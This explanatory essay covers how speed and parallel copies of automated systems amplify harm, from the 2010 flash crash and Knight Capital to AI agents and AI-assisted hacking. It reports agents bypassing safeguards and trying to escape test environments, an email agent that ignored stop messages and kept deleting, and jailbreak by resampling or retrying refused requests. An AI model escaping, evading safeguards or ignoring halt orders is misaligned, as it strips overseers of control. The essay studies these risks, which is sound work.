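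A low rate of misbehavior can still give investigators a lot of work when there are many runs. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that in September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of incidents, such as agents bypassing safeguards or leaving their test environments. Most of the incidents were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Mills's sources said the companies carry out hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage adds up. In one set of tests, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its test environment in 1.5% of runs, though Anthropic had designed those tasks so that escape was the only way to complete them. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts.

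### Copies that fail together

Copies of one program share its flaws, so their failures may not be independent. The failures may be nearly independent when the copies handle unrelated invoices, but if the copies all read the same misleading message, they may all fail at once.

Suppose 1,000 copies each make 1,000 decisions, and each decision has a one-in-a-million chance of failure. The table compares independent failures with failures that affect ten copies or all 1,000 at once.

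| Copies that fail together | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Size of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63% | Usually 1 or 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 9.5% | Usually 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

The expected number of failures is the same in every row, because it depends only on the number of decisions and the average failure rate. Shared flaws make it less likely that anything goes wrong, but they make the worst event much larger. The chance of ten or more failures is about one in nine million if failures are independent, whereas if all the copies fail together, the chance of 1,000 failures is one in 1,000.

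Whether shared flaws are good or bad therefore depends on the kind of harm. If a single failure is a catastrophe, it is better for failures to coincide, because catastrophes then happen on fewer occasions. Coinciding failures are worse when each is manageable alone but many at once are not. For example, a company that can easily absorb one bad payment a year may not survive 1,000 on the same morning.

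Faster hardware and more copies of the program raise N equally, but they differ in how much time people have to catch a repeated mistake. If 1,000 identical forged invoices reach one fast machine that takes 4 seconds to approve each, approving them all takes over an hour, and someone who notices the first bad payments can stop the rest. A thousand slow copies of the program would approve them all within 40 seconds.

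Even separately developed models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. For 349 models tested on another set of questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had built them. Copies of a single model presumably share more errors than any of these pairs.

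*Monoculture* is the usual term for this kind of excess agreement, and how much of it there is depends on what the agreement is compared with. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models will agree more often than simple independence predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if they share no flaw. This matters to a researcher who wants to know why models agree, but an operator has the same problem either way, because all the models still fail on the hard cases.

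Software engineers know the problem from *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write the same program, hoping to avoid making the same mistakes. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tried this with AI agents as the programmers. At least two versions failed together on 429 test inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the versions failed independently.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give a formula for how much a larger group helps. Their example is a market in which each trading agent's orders deviate somewhat from what the true value of a share would justify. If these deviations have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the group's average deviation is

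(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second stays the same. In tests of seven language models, the variance for a single model was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Ten such agents would reduce the total to about 0.011, and a thousand would reduce it to 0.010. If the agents were independent, ten would reduce it to 0.002.

The researchers then simulated markets with different shares of AI traders. When the traders had accurate information, a larger share of AI traders kept the price closer to the true value. In another version, every trader received the same eight comments in each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. The price then strayed further as the share of AI traders rose, and with only AI traders the average error was five to seven times the baseline. Only 42% of the orders from Claude Sonnet 4.6 pushed the price in the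 right direction, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral. The misleading comments also told the traders to act on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they follow instructions. Still, giving every trader the same false message was enough to make a population that had improved the price push it away from the true value.

### When many attempts become deliberation

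If ten copies handle ten different invoices, all ten decisions take effect. But ten copies can also attempt the same task, and a person or program can keep the best result. The copies and the selector together then have a better policy than any one copy. Used this way, running copies in parallel is a form of deliberation, even if each copy has a strict cap on its thinking.

The formula for rare failures also applies to rare successes. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. With s at 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance and fifty give 99.5%. Without a selector to pick out a successful attempt, one chosen at random still succeeds only 10% of the time.

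In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues had an open model attempt a set of real software problems that came with automatic tests. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system at the time. On tasks without an automatic test, they chose an answer by majority vote or with a model that scored the attempts. Both methods stopped improving after a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts continued to produce correct answers.

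The checker's accuracy matters a great deal. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct, and the checker accepts every correct attempt but also 2% of wrong ones. Of every 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 that are correct and 198 that are wrong. The first attempt to pass is therefore correct only 34% of the time, and making more attempts doesn't raise that figure. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong attempts, the figure would be 91%.

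Language models are often poor checkers of one another because they tend to make the same mistakes. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, the grader marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. It also underrated stronger models, because it marked their correct answers as wrong on questions that it had got wrong.

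Attackers often have a better checker than defenders do, since the victim's system may reveal whether an attack worked. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to several small models trained to refuse them. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A harmful answer is rare for someone who asks once, but an attacker can ask 10,000 times and keep the answer that works, and a faster machine shortens that search.

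Many weak attempts can beat fewer strong ones. Jones and colleagues compared two models as writers of attack prompts, assuming that the stronger one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cost at least ten times as much per prompt as Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one of their examples, Sonnet's best attack was better when both models wrote the same number of prompts, but Haiku's was better for the same money because it could write ten times as many. Using their forecasts, they picked the better choice 63% of the time overall, and 79% of the time when the two choices differed by more than a factor of 100.

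### Using the extra power for checks

Copies can also catch errors if one proposes a payment and another checks it. Suppose a check takes as much computing as a decision. A company with ten times the power can then make five times as many decisions and check each one once. The total number of bad payments stays the same if the checks catch 80% of the errors, and rises if they catch fewer. If the company has no more payments to process than before, every error the checks catch reduces the total, and there is enough power to check each decision nine times.

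The benefit of running nine checks depends on whether they miss the same bad payments. If each check independently misses half of them, one in 512 gets past all nine. If all nine miss the same half, half get through, as with a single check.

Voting has the same weakness. If five programs each give a wrong result 10% of the time and fail independently, the majority is wrong in only 0.9% of cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code that twelve models wrote for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of the programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if they had failed independently. In the 10% example, half of the improvement would leave the majority wrong in 5.4% of cases. Voting would still help, but an operator who assumed independence would expect only about a sixth of the errors that occur.

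Extra checks also stop legitimate payments. If each of nine independent checks wrongly flags 1% of them, and a single flag blocks a payment, the company delays 8.6% of its legitimate payments. The company may do better to replace some copies of the model with a different kind of check. For example, a simple rule that compares the bank details on an invoice with the supplier's file could catch a forgery that every copy misses.

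## Fast, simple programs in financial markets

Financial exchanges have the longest record of simple programs that act faster than people. A trading program may follow a narrow rule, such as selling an amount equal to a fixed percentage of the market's trading volume, and many programs finish a trade before a person could read the price. Exchanges time-stamp every trade, so investigators can reconstruct in detail what went wrong on a bad day. But they can't rerun the day with slower programs, so they have to infer how much speed contributed.

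### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 900 points in less than five minutes and regained most of the loss in the next 15, as Golub, Keane and Poon (2012) describe in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US stock markets, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the same day by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their joint report at length.

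According to the regulators, the trouble began with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

The market had averaged about 5,900 contracts a minute over the three previous days. At that volume, the program would have sold about 530 a minute and finished in two hours and twenty minutes. Instead, it sold about 35,000 by 2:45, or 2,700 a minute, because volume was far higher than usual.

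Some of that extra volume came from the program's own sales. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell many times a minute, bought contracts and quickly resold them, often to one another. Investigators called this "hot potato" trading. Suppose that unrelated trading comes to B contracts a minute, and that each contract the program sells changes hands another m times within the minute. The program's sales then settle at

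sales per minute = 0.09B / (1 − 0.09(1 + m))

With no resales, the program sells about 10% of B. Five resales per contract double its pace, and with slightly more than ten there is no stable pace, so sales keep growing. Real resales don't always happen within a single minute, but the formula shows how the program could respond to trading it caused as if it were growing demand.

By 2:45:28, buyers were offering to take fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to an account published by the SEC, the index future fell 12.75 points in the last half-second as various traders sold 1,100 contracts. The last 6 points of that fall took five milliseconds and came from about 400 contracts of *stop orders*, which are orders to sell automatically once the price has fallen to a set level. At its average pace, the mutual fund's program would have sold only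 about 22 contracts in that half-second.

A safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set a new price before trading resumed. The E-mini then stabilized and soon began to recover, but some individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

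The timing suggests that the pause helped, but no one can know whether the E-mini would have recovered without it. The pause interrupted the chain of automatic sales and gave buyers time to place orders, without improving any program's judgment.

More deliberation could have helped during the 13 minutes of the crash before the pause, but not in the five milliseconds when the stop orders took effect. A language model that writes 750 tokens a second could have produced 585,000 tokens in those 13 minutes, easily enough to notice that the price was collapsing and stop selling, though a person would also have had time to do this. In five milliseconds, the model would have written fewer than four tokens.

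### Did the fast traders cause it?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade on May 6 and the three days before, including the account behind each. Of more than 15,000 accounts, they classified 16 as high-frequency traders. These 16 accounts made up about a third of trading volume on the earlier days and 29% on the day of the crash.

The researchers found no significant change in how these accounts traded as prices fell. On all four days, the accounts bought and sold constantly and never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them. In the crash they bought at first, then quickly sold about 2,000 contracts shortly before the pause, while prices fell further. The same behavior that had caused no trouble from Monday to Wednesday may therefore have made Thursday's crash worse.

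Fast and slow short-term intermediaries together held at most 6,000 contracts, far fewer than the mutual fund wanted to sell. Much of the rest went to traders who probably sold shares at the same time to offset their purchases, which would have passed the fall on to the stock market. Kirilenko and colleagues relate this to an economic theory in which a market crashes because a large sale exceeds what intermediaries are willing to hold. Such a crash could happen in a slow market too, but speed is more clearly responsible for how abruptly the price fell at the end and how little time anyone had to react.

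The market data company Nanex disputed the official account, blaming a flood of price quotes, delays in data feeds and bad news from Greece. It argued that the mutual fund's program never pushed prices down, because it only offered contracts at prices that buyers then chose to accept. But a later study by Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of the program's orders were market orders, which sell immediately at the best available price. Nanex also argued that the program made most of its sales after the market had hit bottom. The regulators' figures are consistent with this, since 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts remained unsold at 2:45.

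Kirilenko and colleagues don't provide fully independent support for the official account. All four had worked for the CFTC or under contract to it, and the regulators had relied partly on an early version of their study. Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and pointed to economic news from Europe that had made traders nervous all day.

Investigators also had difficulty explaining a sudden swing in the US government bond market on October 15, 2014. Even with data on individual participants, they found no clear, single cause. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* cites both events as reasons to think that advanced AI could make the financial system less stable. The comparison is reasonable for interactions between programs, but neither event shows how programs that can reason about a falling price would behave.

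### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The case of Knight Capital, a large US broker, is much clearer, because the error came from one company's program. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the error. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying most of its findings.

Knight's system split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It still contained Power Peg, old code that the company had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the system without retesting Power Peg.

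In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the signal once used to switch on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the software to one of eight servers, and nobody checked. When trading opened on August 1, that server responded to the signal by running Power Peg. Without its counter, the code kept sending new orders after customers' orders were already complete.

Only 212 customer orders set off the error. In about 45 minutes, they led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold short another $3.15 billion of shares, which it would have to buy back. It lost over $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

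Knight's employees had several chances to stop it. Starting at 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent them 97 e-mails that mentioned an error with Power Peg. But the company hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30. Senior staff then saw a large position growing in an account for unmatched trades. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

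Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while the orders continued. They then removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

If the faulty program had run at a hundredth of the speed, and trades and losses had fallen in proportion, the same error would have looked like this:

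| | Actual speed | A hundredth of the speed |
|---|---|---|
| Trades in 45 minutes | 4 million | 40,000 |
| Unwanted positions after 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $66.5 million |
| Loss after 45 minutes | $460 million | $4.6 million |
| Time to reach $2 million in positions | 0.8 seconds | 81 seconds |
| Trading time needed to lose $460 million | 45 minutes | 75 hours |

The true loss at the lower speed would probably have been less than $4.6 million, because a hundredth as many trades would have moved prices much less. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades during the error, and the price moved by more than 10%. A smaller error might have taken longer to notice, but 75 hours is more than eleven full trading days, so Knight would have had many more chances to find the fault before losing as much.

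The $2 million in the table was Knight's own limit for the account that held the unmatched trades, but nothing stopped the system from sending orders once the account exceeded it. If an automatic control had stopped the orders at that limit, and Knight had lost the same 7% of its position, the loss would have been about $140,000 at either speed. A control that took a second to act would have let through another $2.5 million of trades at full speed, still a tiny fraction of $6.65 billion.

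The SEC concluded that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". Knight had already seen this in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate prices. The company fixed that problem but didn't consider whether other systems could also send bad orders. In both cases a program that couldn't plan did harm, and in 2012 it did so by repeating one mistake until people managed to stop it.

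### Price swings too short for people to react

Much smaller crashes are common. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) argue that once trading is too fast for people to intervene, it creates a new kind of behavior, not just faster versions of existing behavior. If so, speeding up programs could create risks that nobody would find by studying the same programs at a lower speed.

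An earlier version of the paper, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), counts 18,520 extreme price swings in US shares between 2006 and 2011. To qualify, a price had to move at least ten times in the same direction, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. The researchers place the change in behavior at about 650 milliseconds for falls and 950 for rises, and shorter swings follow a different pattern.

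Golub and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for most of these swings. They examined 5,140 of them from four unusually volatile months and attributed 68% to *intermarket sweep orders*, which let a trader buy or sell through successive price levels on one exchange even if other exchanges have better prices. US rules require the trader only to match the single best price on each other exchange.

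One such fall hit shares of the bank Goldman Sachs on October 7, 2008. The price dropped by 1.6% in less than 400 milliseconds, then immediately returned to its previous level. The drop took 58 trades, 57 of them from sweep orders. A single large sale may have been enough to cause it, without any complicated interaction between programs. But the classification identifies only the type of order, not who or what placed it or why there were so few buyers at that moment.

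The swings still occur in more recent data. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, found 526 in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021 among 100 heavily traded US stocks in each year. The increase isn't good evidence that faster programs made markets less stable, because 444 of the 2021 swings were in American Airlines shares on a single day. Traders who had bet against certain shares had to rush to buy them back that day.

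Henrichs and colleagues think most swings happen because buyers or sellers briefly become scarce. Many swings occurred just after the market opened or just before it closed, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen beforehand. Any trader, human or automated, can widen that gap by cancelling an order. The researchers conclude that it doesn't matter much who cancels, but they didn't have the full lists of waiting orders and couldn't identify the traders, so fast programs may still help cause the shortages.

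These swings aren't always as brief as the one at Goldman Sachs. Right after most of them, the price stayed near its new extreme. It usually became clear within the next 50 to 100 trades whether the price would recover almost completely or only in part.

### Races in which only relative speed matters

Trading firms spend heavily on very small gains in speed, which can be worth the money because the first order to arrive gets the trade. Golub and colleagues mention a $300 million cable under the Atlantic, planned to save five milliseconds, and a $250 million trading system in Singapore that responds in under 90 microseconds (millionths of a second).

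Suppose a trader is offering to sell a contract for $100 when news arrives that makes it worth $101. The trader tries to cancel the offer, while a rival tries to buy at the old price. If the rival's order arrives first, whether by a microsecond or an hour, the rival gains a dollar at the trader's expense. If both become ten times faster, the same one still wins. Economists call trading at an outdated price in this way *sniping*, and Budish, Cramton and Shim based a 2015 theory of the race for speed in markets on it.

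Kirilenko and colleagues found a pattern that fits the theory. In the three days before the flash crash, high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases in which the buyer accepted an existing offer at the lowest price. They bought 58% of the last 100 contracts sold before that price rose, and 15% of the first 100 sold at the new price. The researchers could see completed trades but not failed attempts or cancelled orders, so they couldn't observe the races directly.

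Sniping needs very little intelligence, since the rule is simply to buy when an offer is clearly out of date. Sniping also makes offering to trade more costly. Traders who expect to lose some of these races have to cover their losses by quoting slightly worse prices to everyone, so other investors pay part of the cost of the race.

Fast trading also has benefits. The SEC's order on Knight says that automation has made trades faster and somewhat reduced costs. Even during most of the hour around the flash crash, the gap between the buying and selling price of an E-mini was $12.50 on a contract worth about $55,000, so an investor could buy one and sell it again at a cost of about 0.02%. But a market where small trades are cheap may still be unable to absorb a large one. Nobody was obliged to keep trading E-minis, and on May 6 nearly all the waiting buy orders disappeared.

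### Slowing programs down

Soon after the flash crash, the stock exchanges proposed a five-minute pause in trading any S&P 500 stock whose price had moved more than 10% in the previous five minutes, according to testimony by the SEC. CME Group (2010), which runs the Chicago exchange, urged regulators to require pauses like its own in all markets. The same share trades on several exchanges, so a pause on one may achieve little if the others stay open.

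A threshold of 10% would catch a large crash but miss most of the very short ones. The swings that Golub and colleagues studied averaged about 2.5% and lasted 0.4 seconds. A much lower threshold would catch more of them, but it would also interrupt trading whenever real news moved a price.

Limits that apply before an order reaches the market would have been more useful at Knight. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, had required US brokers to have such limits since 2011, but Knight's own review had concluded that its controls were good enough. The SEC (2013) fined the company $12 million in the agency's first case under the rule.

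Neither measure does much to prevent sniping. Some exchanges use a *speed bump*, a short delay on incoming orders. If the delay applies equally to everyone, the fastest trader still arrives first. The delay helps only if traders can update or cancel their existing offers without waiting, so that they can withdraw an outdated price before someone else trades on it.

Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed *frequent batch auctions* instead. The exchange collects orders for a short time, such as a tenth of a second, and then carries out all trades at a single price. Orders in the same batch compete on price, so it doesn't matter which came first. A trader who is 10 microseconds faster than a rival benefits only when news arrives in the last 10 microseconds or so before a batch closes, which is one time in 10,000 if news arrives at random. Investors would wait up to a tenth of a second for a trade,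 which hardly matters to most of them.

The auction after the CME's five-second pause worked in much the same way. But holding auctions all day wouldn't have created enough buyers for 75,000 contracts or fixed Knight's software, which would have kept sending unwanted orders to every auction until somebody switched it off.

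## AI agents that work faster than people can check

Knight Capital's staff took 45 minutes to stop a faulty program that could only send orders. AI agents can also delete files, rewrite software and break into computer networks. Companies, researchers and governments have begun to record what happens when agents do these things faster than anyone can check. These records are less precise than an exchange's list of trades, and they come from a period when models became faster, cheaper and more capable at the same time.

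### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described on the social network X how an AI agent had deleted email in bulk. The agent was OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model act on the user's own computer. Yue had told it to suggest messages to delete and then wait for approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so much bigger that the agent had to shorten its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait. Yue sent messages from a phone telling it to stop, but it carried on until Yue ran to the computer and shut it down.

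A slower agent could have lost the same instruction. Speed affected how much it could delete before Yue reached the computer. If getting there took a minute, an agent deleting two emails a second would remove 120, and one deleting an email every ten seconds would remove six. A better way to stop the agent would have helped at either speed. A user's message is an input that the agent may read too late or fail to follow, whereas shutting down the program works whatever the agent's policy is.

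Such cases may be rare, since most of the complaints in the large study of real programming sessions involved no irreversible damage.

### How much an agent can do in 35 seconds

OpenAI has built a central off switch for its own work. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company said the switch can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model writing 60 tokens a second, a typical speed for ordinary service, could write another 2,100 tokens in that time. At 750 tokens a second, the top speed of OpenAI's fast service for GPT-5.6 Sol, it could write 26,250. Running several copies at once multiplies both figures.

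| Copies running | Tokens in 35 seconds at 60 a second | Tokens in 35 seconds at 750 a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,100 | 26,250 |
| 100 | 210,000 | 2.6 million |
| 10,000 | 21 million | 262.5 million |

These are upper limits because a halt may take less than 35 seconds. OpenAI's internal jobs may also run at other speeds. A halt would have to take effect within 2.8 seconds to keep the fast model to 2,100 tokens.

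Faster hardware increases an agent's actions less than its tokens. Suppose an agent writes 200 tokens for each action and then waits one second for a tool to respond. In 35 seconds it completes 8 actions at 60 tokens a second and 27 at 750. It writes 12.5 times faster but acts only about three and a half times as often. However, a single action may start a script that does thousands of things, and the script could keep running after the model's output stops unless the halt also covers the computer running it.

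The 35 seconds begin only when someone gives the order to halt. If people need ten minutes to notice a problem and decide to act, the agent has 635 seconds, enough for 38,100 tokens at the lower speed and 476,250 at the higher one. Making the halt instantaneous would reduce these figures by less than 6%. A monitoring program that gave the order after five seconds would reduce them by 94%, although it would also stop some harmless jobs.

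### More code than people can review

Software companies usually rely on a slower safeguard, in which a colleague reads each proposed change to a program, called a *pull request*, before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests per developer doubled, and the share of changes that developers later undid didn't rise. If that share stayed the same, the number of bad changes still doubled, just as the payment model's errors would double on a machine twice as fast.

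The result is encouraging about average quality, but it doesn't show whether reviewers kept up. If a developer reviews colleagues' work for eight hours a week, going from 10 changes to 20 cuts the time for each from 48 minutes to 24, which may be enough. But developers only revert mistakes they find, so the share of reverted changes could also have stayed the same because hurried reviewers missed more problems. And because the company had demanded more output, some developers may have split their work into smaller changes, which are easier to get right.

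According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match.

By Amdahl's law, if coding became 2.8 times faster and releases 1.3 times more frequent, coding took up roughly 36% of the original process. Even infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by only 56%. The other 64% includes reviewing, deciding what to build, testing and preparing the release. This estimate assumes that more coding activity means faster coding, but developers may also have put more code into each release. The figures are consistent with human review being the bottleneck, but other steps could also explain them. The downloads suggest that demand for new software is another limit.

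This kind of bottleneck also limits harm, because faulty code can't affect customers while it waits for review. If a company drops the review to release software sooner, mistakes reach customers as fast as the agent makes them.

### The rise in AI-assisted attacks

Attackers have less reason to check their agents' work, since a failed attempt usually does them little harm. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's computer security agency, published a post about AI-assisted attacks, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in these attacks since September. Attackers were using software designed for authorized security tests, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

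The agency said that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent. None of the weaknesses were new, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. This fits the forecast in its annual review. According to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), AI is highly likely to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but unlikely to change their goals.

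Johnson also describes an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, citing a talk by Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike. The attacker chose the target and gave an agent only basic instructions. The agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

The sharpest increase in the published figures comes from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal data within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) gives the regulator's count of 830 reports of unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month from April to June. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives 303 for the whole of September, so the daily rate rose about fivefold from September to October.

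Attacks may have risen by less than reports, because when someone breaks into a cloud provider, each affected customer may file a report. Companies also report breaches when they discover them, so some of October's cases may have begun earlier. On the other hand, the count leaves out financial and telecommunications firms. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the published figures don't separate those from the rest.

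The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), a warning issued on December 5, describes campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors around the world. It lists faster decisions and rapid changes to failed requests among the signs of an AI agent. "Super intelligence" in the title means artificial intelligence and is unrelated to Bostrom's term. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that a presidential order directs agencies to use the new wording. The warning doesn't give the number of attacks or the amount of damage.

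Security companies have better information about severity. Most of the 16 technology, insurance and security firms in a Reuters survey reported large increases in breaches in October, often between 30% and 100% (Claims Journal, *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge*, 2026). Rapid7 handled 41% more incidents than a year earlier, but the number of severe ones stayed level, so their share fell by almost a third. This is roughly what we would expect if attackers made many more attempts without getting better at them.

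Other figures don't fit this pattern. Sophos had no more incidents than a year earlier but billed 23% more hours, which suggests that incidents took more work. In Japan, four of October's 830 breaches affected more than ten million people each, compared with two such breaches in the previous six months. Those numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they are no evidence that the extra breaches were all minor.

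### Speed, price, access or skill

The rival explanation for the rise is that AI models became better at hacking. The NCSC's statements lend some support to both views. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency said the agents' tools offer "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. But it also said the software that runs the agents contributes to "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true if the agents let people combine existing tools that they couldn't have combined on their own. The title of another post the agency published a week later, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, more clearly supports the rival explanation.

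The strongest evidence for greater skill is a controlled test described in the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The test used a simulated company network with stronger security than the institute's earlier ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, failed every time.

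Faster hardware probably wouldn't have changed Sol's result. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network. Without defenders to outrun, a faster model gains nothing unless the testers limit its running time. Thesis9 also notes that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start, and the institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. The test therefore shows a large increase in skill, but it is weaker evidence of what the public versions of these models would do against a defended company.

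The attackers in the NCSC's and CrowdStrike's accounts mostly didn't need such models. Loui said that older, easily available models worked well enough, and that if one refused, an attacker could try again in a new session. Those models were available before September, so their capabilities alone can't explain why attacks rose when they did.

The software around the model is a better candidate. Johnson describes systems that guide a model's actions, manage its memory and decide when a person needs to step in. The NCSC said that such software lets agents search exhaustively and learn from their failures immediately. An old model inside this software can build on earlier attempts, as Vinge's captive could with notes on the wall. The model and this software together make a new program with a different policy, so the attacks aren't a clean case of the same program running faster.

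Price and access changed too. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run in the simulated network took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. At that price, $5,000 pays for 100 such runs, compared with ten if each cost $500. A lower price gives an attacker more copies or more attempts, without making any single attack quicker. Illegal resellers also give access to people whom a model's developer would block. Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users are now distinguished by how well they coordinate AI systems rather than by technical skill.

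The timing suggests that skilled models weren't enough by themselves to cause a surge in attacks. On September 22, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, but attacks hadn't risen comparably. Leading models could evidently find weaknesses well before attacks surged. Attackers may have needed a few more months to get cheap access and ready-made software, although the models also kept improving during that time.

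The attack reports are fairly good evidence that a larger number of ordinary attacks can do a lot of harm. They are much weaker evidence about the effect of speed, because an attacker with 100 slow agents could cause a similar rise in breaches. Researchers could separate the two effects by running one model with the same software against a simulated network whose defenders need a fixed time to respond, and changing only how fast the model writes. If the model broke in more often when it wrote faster, skill, price and access couldn't be the reason.

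### Faster defenders

Defenders can use fast programs too. In a November 3 speech reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said that AI lets people find and fix flaws "faster than ever". Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand flaws in one month. *AI Security 2026* (Sophos, 2026) also concludes that AI speeds up familiar work for both attackers and defenders, and it finds limited evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. Sophos sells security services, but it has no obvious reason to play down the novelty of the threat.

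A simple model shows how these speeds interact. Suppose attackers examine an organization at random times, on average once every A days, and its staff fix a new weakness after F days. The chance that an attacker finds the weakness first is

1 − e^(−F/A)

| Average time between attackers' visits | Fixed after 30 days | Fixed after 3 days | Fixed after 7 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 days | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
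| 30 days | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 3 days | Almost 100% | 63% | 9.5% |

If attackers become 100 times faster and the staff stay the same, the chance that the attackers find a weakness in time rises from 9.5% to almost 100%. If the staff also become 100 times faster, the chance stays at 9.5%. It depends only on the ratio of the two speeds, as in the race between traders to cancel and accept an outdated offer. The attackers in this model get no better at hacking, so it shows how speed alone could raise harm. Attackers who already find nearly every weakness in time gain almost nothing from more speed.

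F may be several years for a weakness that nobody knows about. The NCSC gives the example of a forgotten key, which could once have gone unnoticed for years but can now be found in minutes by an attacker's agent. An organization that searches its own systems with a similar agent could find the key first. The FBI recommends automated testing because occasional tests by people measure only how well a network withstands attacks at a human pace.

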